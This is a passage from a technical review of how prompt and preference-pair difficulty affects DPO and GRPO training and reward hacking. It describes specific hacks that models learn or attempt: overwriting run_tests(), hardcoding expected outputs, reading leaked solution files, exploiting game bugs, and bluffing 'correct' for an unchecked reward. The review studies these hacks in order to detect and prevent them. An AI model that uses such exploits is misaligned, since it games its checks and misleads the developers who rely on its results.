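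Gao and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model, both as the judge in these runs and to investigate why the hard pairs did harm. A reward model can overrate the same habits that a policy learns from preference data. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results provide some independent support, but Gao and colleagues did not measure reward hacking.

Removing hard pairs also changed the mix of subjects. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs instead of half, the score was 28.6%. They attribute the drop to discarding many pairs that involved mathematics and to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational form that the test did not accept. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

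### Why the hard pairs did harm

The most obvious explanation is wrong labels. To test it, Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still declined when training reached them. This shows only that most of the labels were not wrong, because if a third of them had been, swapping them all would have left two-thirds wrong.

Gao and colleagues got better evidence by swapping only the labels that ArmoRM disagreed with. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 15.9%. Correcting labels therefore recovered little of the gain from removing hard pairs, although ArmoRM may have missed some errors.

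Wrong labels do seem common at the very end of the ranking. In one of the three hardest pairs that Gao and colleagues print, the prompt asks the model to punctuate a line about a ferry trip along the Inside Passage. The rejected answer only punctuates the line, while the preferred answer also adds a long description of the coast. Around the 60th percentile, where performance started to fall, the labels looked correct and the tasks needed skills that a small model may lack. One task asked for the sum of an 8-digit and a 15-digit number, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.

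Sorting the pairs could also have caused the decline, if the model forgot what it had learnt from easy pairs once it moved on to hard ones. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help. Changing the learning rate did not reduce or delay the decline. These tests and the swap of the hardest 40% used only Mistral-7B and a dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the hard pairs were beyond the models' capacity, and tested this with Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. They trained each model ten times on pairs sorted from easy to hard, fitted a parabola to its win rate, and took the peak as the best share of the data to train on. The peak was at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. The trend supports their explanation, but it rests on three sizes from one model family and on the same small dataset. A difficulty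 ranking made with the 3-billion-parameter model also helped the 7-billion-parameter one, though slightly less than that model's own ranking did.

### A method that keeps the pairs Selective DPO removes

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They use a model that has already been through preference training to calculate the implicit reward gap $m$ for every pair, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

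Validation loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which rises as $m$ falls. If both methods used the same model to calculate $m$, they would rank the pairs identically, and Qi and colleagues would keep the pairs that Gao and colleagues consider most harmful.

Qi and colleagues justify their choice with the gradient. Among pairs that the model ranks correctly, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is largest when $m$ is close to 0, so the model should learn the most from these pairs. It is also least certain about them. But this argument applies only to gaps of zero or more, and Qi and colleagues themselves call negative gaps undesirable. They rank pairs by the signed value of $m$, so the most negative gaps come first. If the model prefers the rejected answer in more than 10% of the pairs, it does so in every selected pair, and wrong labels should be overrepresented among those pairs.

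The selected pairs still did better than random ones. The results below are accuracy on RewardBench for reward models and length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for policies trained with DPO.

| Dataset | Reward model, smallest gaps (10%) | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs | DPO, smallest gaps (10%) | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
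| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Most of the policies' improvement did not depend on the selection. Their win rate was 2.6% before DPO, and training on a random tenth of the pairs raised it to between 16.6% and 19.6%. Choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps instead added 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a simple calculation gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for each win rate. None of the four gains is convincing on its own, but all are in the same direction.

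Qi and colleagues also say that their reward models, trained on a smaller set, beat those trained on all the data in over 67.5% of cases. Their table shows this in 11 of 20 comparisons, or 55%. Their models had higher total accuracy on one of the four datasets.

Their method outperformed a baseline attributed to Gao and colleagues on every dataset. But they describe the baseline as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works. They also restricted it to 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs gives poor results because only the simplest remain, so the comparison is not a fair test of keeping the easiest half.

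### Small gaps between good answers and between bad ones

A reward gap can also come from outside the policy, such as from GPT-4's ratings. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's response pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Performance was best with the largest gaps and worst with the smallest.

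They then showed that the harm depended on the loss. They used DPO on pairs whose ratings differed by at least half a point, then trained the model to imitate the preferred answers in the other 7,387 pairs. This worked better than DPO alone. Imitation avoids likelihood displacement because it directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. A pair that does harm under DPO can therefore still contain a good answer to imitate.

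Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, argue that the gap is not enough on its own, because two excellent answers and two terrible ones can have the same gap. Their map places each prompt by the mean and variance of its answers' scores:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\mu)^2.$$

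When each prompt has two answers, ranking prompts by variance gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the gap. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, and Lee and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to one from GPT-4o. They put the third of the prompts with the highest variance in one group and split the rest equally into high-quality and low-quality groups. They then trained models on each group with DPO and with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval.

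| Training data | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, SimPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low variance, high quality | 17.7% | 25.2% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| Low variance, low quality | 11.6% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| All data | 18.2% | 17.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

The best third of the prompts for Llama-3-8B were hard in that their answers were difficult to tell apart, but easy in that the answers' average score was high. Low variance alone was much less useful. A random half of the low-variance prompts gave a win rate of 13.7% with DPO and 8.6% with SimPO.

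The advantage over a random third seems reliable for Llama-3-8B with DPO. Over three seeds, the selected third averaged 16.8%, a random third 13.2%, and the full set slightly more than either, at 18.0%. (Lee and colleagues call these SimPO runs, but the numbers match their DPO results.) The selection made little difference for Mistral-7B with DPO, or on a smaller dataset with human labels.

Lee and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B contradict those of Pang and colleagues. Both teams used UltraFeedback and DPO, but Pang's team got its best results with large gaps, while Lee's got its worst with high variance. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. When Lee's team used GPT-4's ratings instead of similarity to a reference, in an experiment with SimPO, the high-variance third did slightly better than the low-quality third (5.0% against 4.4%), though the high-quality third did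 far better than both (16.3%).

Different measures often identify different pairs as hard. Gao and colleagues divided their pairs into three levels of validation loss and found that the gaps in GPT-4's ratings and in ArmoRM's scores overlapped heavily between levels. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise report that explicit gaps, which come from an outside scorer, often contradict the policy's implicit gaps.

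Huang and colleagues propose choosing pairs by how far the implicit gap falls short of the explicit one. Suppose two pairs both have an implicit gap of 0.2, and an outside scorer gives the first an explicit gap of 3 and the second an explicit gap of 0.2, on a comparable scale. The policy still has a clear difference to learn from the first pair but almost nothing to learn from the second. *Less is More* (2025) instead combines the two gaps and favors pairs where they are large. Both proposals favor a large explicit gap, but a small implicit gap raises a pair's priority under the first and lowers it under the second.

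### Difficulty without labelling errors

In real data, it is hard to separate difficulty from errors in the scores. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues therefore assume an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. They define an easy pair as one whose true scores are far apart, and compare easy and hard data in reward model training, DPO and GRPO.

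Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially with small models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or exceeded training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. Wrong labels therefore cannot be the only reason small gaps are less useful. The effect of model size also fits Gao and colleagues' results with Qwen-2.5.

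One reason may be that labels for close pairs contain little information even when the raters are careful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better answer only 55% of the time when the true score gap is 0.2, but 95% of the time when it is 3. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the error in estimating a reward model's expected loss from a sample is smaller when the score differences are larger and more consistent. In the paper's experiments, filtering for large differences produced more accurate reward models and better policies after RLHF.

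A better reward model leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit, so this kind of filtering could reduce hacking indirectly. The experiments with an oracle are less relevant to hacking, because a policy cannot exploit a scorer that is always right.

### Hard prompts with DPO and with reinforcement learning

The DPO experiment most like Pre-PPO is in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, by Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025). They ranked the prompts in UltraFeedback by the average reward-model score of ten answers from the policy, which is close to a trial-run reward. For training, they sampled five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with random samples of the same size from the rest.

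| Starting model | Win rate before training | After training on the hardest quarter | After training on easier prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Training on hard prompts improved all three models, but the first two gained more from easier ones. Removing the hardest quarter of prompts from the full set also helped those two slightly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest of the three at the start, did about equally well with both kinds of prompt. Whether a prompt is too hard therefore seems to depend on how good the model already is, as well as on its size.

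Xiao and colleagues suspected that the preferred answers to hard prompts were poor. But the final model did not improve when they sampled 20 answers instead of five, or when they took the preferred answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. Sorting the prompts from easy to hard did not help either.

A low average score in their ranking may reflect the type of request more than its difficulty, because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts. Pre-PPO partly avoids this problem by normalising scores within each domain. Xiao and colleagues found that two reward models ranked the prompts similarly, but both could tend to score the same subjects low.

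The effect of hard examples also depends on the training algorithm. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) used both DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF, the collection of conversations that Amazon later used for its prompts. DPO reached a reward score of 1.907 with about 20,000 easy pairs and 1.859 with all 80,000, so the hard pairs lowered its score. PPO scored higher with all the prompts than with only the easy or only the hard ones, although a PPO policy can also raise a reward-model score by hacking.

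Studies of GRPO disagree about which difficulty works best. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* favours easy data, while *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports the largest gains on GSM8K from the hardest tenth of examples. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds that medium difficulty works best, and attributes the poor results of its hardest group to problems the policy never solved.

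### How much of the conflict is real

Pre-PPO and Selective DPO do not directly contradict each other. Pre-PPO ranked prompts by the scores of the policy's own answers and trained with PPO, while Selective DPO ranked pairs of stored answers and trained with DPO. A hard pair can change a DPO policy a lot, because the factor that scales the gradient is largest when the policy ranks the answers wrongly. In PPO, a prompt that is too hard for the policy usually has little effect unless a rollout earns a high score by mistake.

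An example that looks easy can also have a different problem in each setting. At ByteDance, a very high score was often the result of a hack. In Selective DPO, a low validation loss means only that a model trained on other labels can predict this one. If the raters favoured long answers, pairs that followed this bias would be easy to predict, and Selective DPO would keep them. This could be one reason why its answers were longer. Filtering out hard pairs may therefore strengthen a bias that runs through the dataset.

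The disagreement between Gao and Qi is harder to explain. Both used DPO and measured difficulty by the implicit reward gap, but one team improved its models by removing pairs with small or negative gaps and the other by keeping them. The teams used different models to calculate the gap and kept different shares of the data. A fair test would use one ranking and one starting model, and compare equal numbers of pairs from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking with a random sample. It should also measure bias towards length and other stylistic features, since neither team reports a hack rate.

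A developer choosing prompts for RLHF usually has no stored answer pairs to rank, so validation loss and the gap between two answers are more useful for cleaning the reward model's preference data. For the prompts themselves, the practical measures are reward in a trial run and, where a verifier can check the answers, success rate.

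## Choosing prompts by success rate, and the risk in very hard ones

When a verifier marks each answer right or wrong, a developer can measure how often the policy succeeds on each prompt and keep the prompts it solves sometimes but not always. Many teams that train on mathematics and code filter prompts this way because it saves computation and often improves results. However, the measured success rate includes hacks that the verifier marks right.

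### Why a success rate of one half gives the largest updates

Suppose the verifier accepts a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt. Each reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is $p$. If GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, an accepted rollout has an advantage of $1-p$ and a rejected one $-p$. The average squared advantage is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

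which is also the variance of the reward. It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, because all the rollouts then earn the same reward. Its derivative, $1-2p$, is 0 at $p=0.5$, where the variance peaks at 0.25. At $p=0.1$ the variance is 0.09, and at $p=0.01$ it is about 0.01.

A group of rollouts can also give no signal by chance. As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, all $G$ rollouts get the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For 16 rollouts, this is 85% when $p$ is 0.01, 19% when $p$ is 0.1, and almost zero when $p$ is 0.5.

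*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation does not move the peak. The division does give hard prompts more weight, though. If the verifier accepts one of 16 rollouts, the total positive advantage is 23% of its maximum without the division and 48% with it.

A large advantage does not guarantee that the policy learns something useful. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, show that the variance of a prompt's gradient is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, but this variance is noise in the update. Their approximation drops the squared length of the average gradient, which is the part that improves the policy. Still, the same factor limits that part. If $S$ is the average squared length of the gradient of an answer's log-probability, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

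$$\|\nabla p\|^2\le p(1-p)\,S.$$

A model tends to learn little in one training step from a prompt with a success rate near 0 or 1. It can learn more from a prompt with a rate near one half, though it doesn't always.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer another argument for one half. They calculate how far the starting policy is from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

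$$D=\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta}.$$

They then state that $D$ is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. This bound is wrong, because at $p=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ it gives 0.125 but $D$ is only 0.120. $D$ is close to the bound only when the penalty is strong. When $\beta$ is 0.1, $D$ is largest at a success rate of about 10%, because the policy has more to gain on a harder prompt. The size of the updates and the experimental results are better reasons to prefer a success rate of one half.

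### Filtering before training

To apply a fixed filter, a developer samples perhaps 16 answers per prompt from the starting policy and keeps the prompts with success rates between two thresholds, such as 20% and 80%. The developer has to do this only once, but success rates change as the policy learns.

*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 school mathematics problems during GRPO training. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%, and half of the problems ended at least 12.5 percentage points from their starting rates. Progress was uneven. 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once by 12.5 points or more, but only 5% did so by 25 points or more. Some of the smaller reversals may be sampling noise, because an estimate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of 12.5 points when the true rate is 50%.

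### Filtering during training

An online filter uses rollouts the current policy has just produced. The best-known version is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced as part of a modified GRPO. At each step, the system samples 16 rollouts per prompt and discards every prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. It keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full, which took 512 prompts in the paper's experiments. A discarded prompt can return in a later step.

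Yu and colleagues used dynamic sampling to stop the effective batch from shrinking as more prompts reached a 100% success rate. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%, a gain of between two and three problems. The gain from dynamic sampling might have been smaller or larger without the other changes.

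Dynamic sampling also requires extra rollouts. Yu and colleagues found that this hardly affected total training time, because the model needed fewer steps and each step already had to wait for its longest answers. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that its model was more accurate without dynamic sampling after about step 75, and that the extra rollouts used considerably more compute.

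Bae and colleagues tried narrower ranges of success rates. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and kept the prompts within the chosen range, continuing until they had 16 for the update. The prompts that the system had tried least often came first. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests for a three-billion-parameter model.

| Prompts kept, by measured success rate | Average score |
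|---|---:|
| All prompts | 26.3% |
| Above 0 | 24.9% |
| Below 1 | 24.2% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 28.1% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

The paper prints 27.3% in the fourth row, but the five scores average 28.1%. A fixed filter with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 scored 26.3% when the starting policy estimated the success rates and 28.4% when a larger model estimated them. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, the 0.3 to 0.7 filter raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

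The results favour a middle range but don't show which thresholds are best. Removing only the prompts at one end lowered the score, while removing those at both ends raised it. This is odd because these prompts produce no update from the correctness reward. Small additional rewards for format and language may have affected the scores, or the scores may vary by a point or two by chance.

A very narrow range also wastes rollouts. If a prompt's true acceptance rate is one half, the rate measured from 16 rollouts falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Bae and colleagues found that the narrowest filter needed the fewest updates to overtake ordinary GRPO but took longer overall than wider ones.

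### Learning-Zone Energy

Cui and colleagues rank prompts by a score instead of using thresholds. Their Learning-Zone Energy for a prompt at step $t$ is

$$E_t=(1-p_0)\cdot 4p_t(1-p_t)\cdot(1+0.3\,m_t),$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate before training, $p_t$ is the current rate, and $m_t$ is the current rate minus a running average of earlier ones. The score is highest for prompts that started out hard, now succeed about half the time and are improving. If a prompt's success rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 and its running average is 0.4, its score is 0.93. A prompt that started at 0.7 and has settled at 0.5 scores 0.30.

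At each step, the system samples eight rollouts for every prompt in the batch, adds random noise to the scores and updates the policy on the top 40%. An optional stage stops sampling prompts that the policy has solved every time for two epochs (passes through the data), but occasionally retests them. As printed, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than almost any score, so the ranking would be mostly random. Cui and colleagues call the noise small, so their code may scale it down.

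They compared the method with several alternatives on the same training problems. The figures are averages over three mathematics tests, using each method's best scores at any point in training.

| Prompts used for updates | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| All prompts | 32.6% | 47.5% |
| Random selection at the same rate | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Fixed filter, removing prompts always or never solved | 35.3% | 46.6% |
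| Learning-Zone Energy | 37.9% | 50.0% |

The comparison with random selection shows that the gain did not come merely from updating on fewer prompts. The gains on individual tests are smaller than the reported percentages suggest. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's score rose from 12.2% to 17.8%, a relative improvement of 45.9% but a difference of less than two of the 30 problems. Cui and colleagues estimate that the method cuts training computation by 36%. They tested it only on mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, and they say that noisy rewards remain untested.

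### How hacks corrupt the filter

If the policy solves a prompt correctly in one of 16 rollouts and hacks it in seven, the verifier accepts eight rollouts. The measured success rate is 50%, which every filter described above treats as ideal, but the true success rate is 6%. Training on this prompt gives seven-eighths of the positive reinforcement to hacks. The next table applies the 0.3 to 0.7 filter to this prompt and four others.

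| Correct rollouts | Accepted hacks | Rejected rollouts | Measured success rate | True success rate | Filter |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 50% | 50% | Keeps |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 50% | 6% | Keeps |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 0% | Keeps |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 6% | 6% | Removes |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 75% | 75% | Removes |

The last row matters because, under GRPO, prompts that the policy usually solves do the most to discourage hacks that the verifier catches. A filter that drops prompts with success rates above 0.7 removes this protection.

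Dynamic sampling can reinforce hacks on unsolvable prompts. Suppose the policy never solves a prompt but hacks it 1% of the time. About 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no hack, and the system discards them. It keeps the other 15%, in which the only rewarded answers are hacks. If the policy later hacks the prompt every time, the system discards it as solved, but by then the policy has learnt the hack.

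Some methods try to learn more from hard prompts, which could make this worse. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for neglecting them and draws more rollouts on prompts with few successes. With 256 rollouts instead of 16, the chance of finding the hack in the example rises from 15% to 92%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare accepted answers, and would do the same for a rare hack.

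Learning-Zone Energy could give newly hacked prompts the highest priority. Suppose the policy never solved a prompt at the start, then found a hack that raised the measured success rate to 0.5, with a running average of 0.2. The prompt would score 1.09, higher than either honest prompt in the earlier example. A sudden rise from zero could come from real progress or from a newly discovered hack.

An online filter might also let a shared hack grow for longer. In the simplified model described earlier, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 60% of prompts declines once the policy's pass rate rises above 60%. A filter that holds each batch's pass rate near 50% could prevent that decline, provided the verifier still accepted the answer on 60% of the filtered prompts. This is only an inference from Li and colleagues' theory, as they did not test such filters.

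### Re-estimating success with held-out tests

For coding prompts, a developer can use the audit described earlier to correct the success rates, with tests that are neither visible to the policy nor part of the training reward:

1. Run the held-out tests on the programs that the training tests accept, using clean copies of any files that the policy could have edited.
2. Divide the number of programs that pass both sets by the total number of rollouts. This estimates the true success rate.
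3. Apply the difficulty filter to this estimate.

In the earlier example, only the eight accepted programs need a second check. If only one of them passes, the estimated success rate falls from 50% to 6%. If there are only a few tests, the developer should write new ones for the second check, because taking some from the training set would make the verifier easier to hack. The developer also needs to update the estimates during training, at least for prompts whose measured success rate has risen quickly.

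Held-out tests make mistakes too, as Zhang found with the additional tests for Python exercises. A developer can label a sample of programs by hand to estimate $a$, the share of correct programs that pass the held-out tests, and $b$, the share of incorrect programs that pass. If a share $s$ of the accepted programs passes, the estimated share that is correct is

$$q=\frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

For example, if $a$ is 0.9, $b$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.3, then $q$ is 0.25. Multiplying $q$ by the measured success rate gives the corrected estimate. For answers without tests, such as medical advice, a panel of stronger judges can replace the held-out tests.

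### Hacking by finished models on harder tasks

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured whether models hack more when a task is harder. They gave five models three games: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. The models could also browse a mock file system that contained the solution and the game's code, which had a deliberate bug. A program recorded a hack whenever a model read the solution or used the bug.

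Each game had five difficulty levels. In Wordle, for example, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two, and in the Tower of Hanoi the number of disks rose from three to seven. Roth and colleagues ran every model ten times at each level of each game. Hack rates rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

The experiment tested finished models without training them, so it cannot show whether hard prompts teach a policy to hack. With ten runs, a hack rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Some recorded hacks may also have been accidental. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model could trigger the bug by putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and it has more chances to make this mistake in longer games.

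In another experiment, Roth and colleagues kept the task the same, and hack rates fell as they made the solution file harder to find. Two models hacked every game when the instructions gave the file's location and none when they had to look for it. A hard task therefore leads to hacking only if the model can find a hack.

*EvilGenie* (2025) tested coding models and found that the ones that solved more problems hacked less. Its results don't show whether stronger models hack less in general or only on problems that have become easy for them.

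### Training experiments on hard and unsolvable tasks

The best evidence from training comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. In their coding task, a model reads a program and says whether it is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward $r$ only if that input works. If it says "correct", it earns $b$ without any check. On a buggy program, saying "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive when

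$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

A harder task lowers $p$ and makes the bluff more attractive. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this mainly on logic puzzles with a similar reward, using models with three billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the success rate was 0.77 on puzzles with two levels of reasoning and 0.66 on those with three. If $r$ is 1.4 times $b$, the ratio is about 1.08 for the easier puzzles and 0.92 for the harder ones. In their puzzle runs, the models stayed honest whenever the ratio was above 1. In three runs on the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the models ended up giving the honest verdict only 20% to 47% of the time.

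They then trained the model on the harder puzzles, rewarding only valid proofs, which raised its success rate to 0.77. When they next rewarded bluffs too, with the same payoffs as before, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The puzzles were no easier, but the model was better at them, so the risk depended on how often it could succeed honestly.

The threshold was not exact, because a policy can improve quickly enough to recover. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, all four runs recovered when a program checked the honest attempts, but all four collapsed into bluffing when those attempts received random rewards with the same starting average. In the runs that rewarded only valid proofs, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%. The experiments show what happens when a bluff is always available and always rewarded, which is true of few ordinary prompts.

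*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used unsolvable tasks to induce hacking. Its 103 coding problems had deliberately incorrect tests, and a policy could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. The researchers also trained comparison models on a version with these loopholes closed, and those models did not hack. This supports the idea that an available exploit matters, but without a matching set of solvable problems, it does not show how much the incorrect tests contributed.

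*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for hacking on hard science questions. A reward for the final answer gives no credit for giving up, so a policy does better by guessing an answer and checking whether it fits. The paper presents this as a conjecture and does not test it by training a model.

### When hard prompts are safe

Shen and colleagues claimed that the challenging prompts selected by Pre-PPO were less prone to hacking. This claim and the evidence above can both be right, because whether hard prompts lead to hacking depends on whether the policy can find an exploit and whether the scorer rejects ordinary failed attempts.

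| | Scorer rejects failed attempts | Scorer accepts some failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit within reach | Every failed rollout scores 0, so an unsolved prompt has no effect | Lucky guesses and wrong answers that pass weak tests earn the reward |
| Exploit within reach | The exploit earns most or all of the reward | Both exploits and wrong answers earn the reward |

Using hard prompts limits hacking only in the top-left case. In the other cases, a larger share of the reward goes to bad answers as prompts get harder. If $t$ is the true success rate and $h$ is the rate of accepted hacks, hacks make up $h/(t+h)$ of the accepted answers. With $h$ at 2%, this share is 4% when the policy solves the prompt half the time and 67% when the policy solves it 1% of the time.

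A reward model scores some bad stories higher than others instead of rejecting them all, so GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring ones even if all 16 stories are poor. Pre-PPO may still have chosen safer prompts, but because of their low scores late in the trial run rather than their difficulty.

A developer can look for exploits before training. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from its coding tasks, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a separate "hack agent" that then searched for remaining weaknesses. If a hard prompt has an exploit, the developer should fix the exploit or remove the prompt. If it has none and the policy never solves it, the prompt wastes rollouts but does little harm. *Max Out GRPO Signal* makes such prompts useful by giving the policy the beginning of a correct solution and adjusting its length to bring the success rate close to a target. Correct answers then become more common,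 so a hack that appears later would receive less of the reinforcement.

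## Ordering the prompts and predicting hacking before a run

After choosing the prompts, a developer has to decide when to train on each one. The order can change how a run ends, because an update reinforces only what the policy is doing at that point. Suppose the tests for a difficult coding problem accept a hack. Training on the problem before the policy has ever tried the hack does no harm, but if a quarter of the rollouts already use it, the update makes the hack more common, possibly on other prompts too.

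### Code first, then mathematics, then everything

Shen and colleagues ordered ByteDance's prompts largely by how much they trusted the scorer. They started training with coding prompts alone, because unit tests are harder to fool than a judge. They then gradually added mathematics prompts, for which the judge compares responses with a correct solution, and added the remaining prompts last.

One aim was to let the policy reach its best performance on prompts without a correct solution before it learnt to hack them. In an earlier run, scores on those tasks peaked at around step 2,100. If such prompts were added halfway through a 4,000-step run, and the policy learnt to hack them at the same pace, the run would end just before scores began to fall.

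On the smaller model, the coding score had passed the baseline's plateau by step 1,000. This is partly because the policy had trained mostly on coding until then, so the final scores are a better test. On the larger model, adding the schedule to Pre-PPO raised the overall score on the harder test set by only 0.3 points. Coding gained 1.2 points and science and mathematics gained 1.1, while tasks unlike those in training lost 0.8.

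These results don't separate the effect of prompt order from that of prompt proportions. The schedule gave coding a larger share of early training, so the policy may have seen more coding prompts in total. A comparison run with the same number of prompts of each kind, in random order, would have isolated the effect of order. Shen and colleagues also don't report a hack rate for the schedule.

### Two loopholes in coding problems

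The most direct evidence on prompt order and hacking comes from SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues built at Google Research. For a given recipe (a starting policy, an ordered set of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt), SimHack predicts the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that hacking depends on how training unfolds as well as on how well developers specify the reward.

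Deng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either the full tests or a weaker check. The weaker check was a deliberate loophole with two versions.

In the first version, Overwrite, the prompt says that a function named `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but does not show it. The policy can write its own `run_tests()`, which the weaker check then runs. In the second, Lazy, the prompt asks for the most minimalist code that passes the examples in the problem, and the weaker check runs only those examples. The policy can therefore copy the expected outputs into its program.

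Each rollout is classed as correct, hack or other. In Lazy, a hack passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests. A program that passes every visible example but only some of the hidden tests counts as "other", because it may be an honest attempt with a bug.

The broader Overwrite label covers programs that fail the full tests but pass their own, as well as any program with a harmful `run_tests()`, even if its solution is correct. A test function is harmful if it accepts a program that always returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the full tests. The last condition might apply when a policy solves the problem and adds a few simple tests in good faith, so some recorded hacks may be harmless.

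The full dataset has 325 runs across 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts. All but 20 runs used the Overwrite loophole.

### How the simulator works

The simulator does not track the model's parameters. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, and it changes these probabilities as training proceeds. A simulated run works as follows:

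1. Sample many answers from the starting policy to estimate the three probabilities for each prompt.
2. Take the next batch of prompts from the proposed order.
3. Draw a class for each rollout at random, using the prompt's current probabilities.
4. Compute each rollout's advantage and update the probabilities of every prompt, including those outside the batch.
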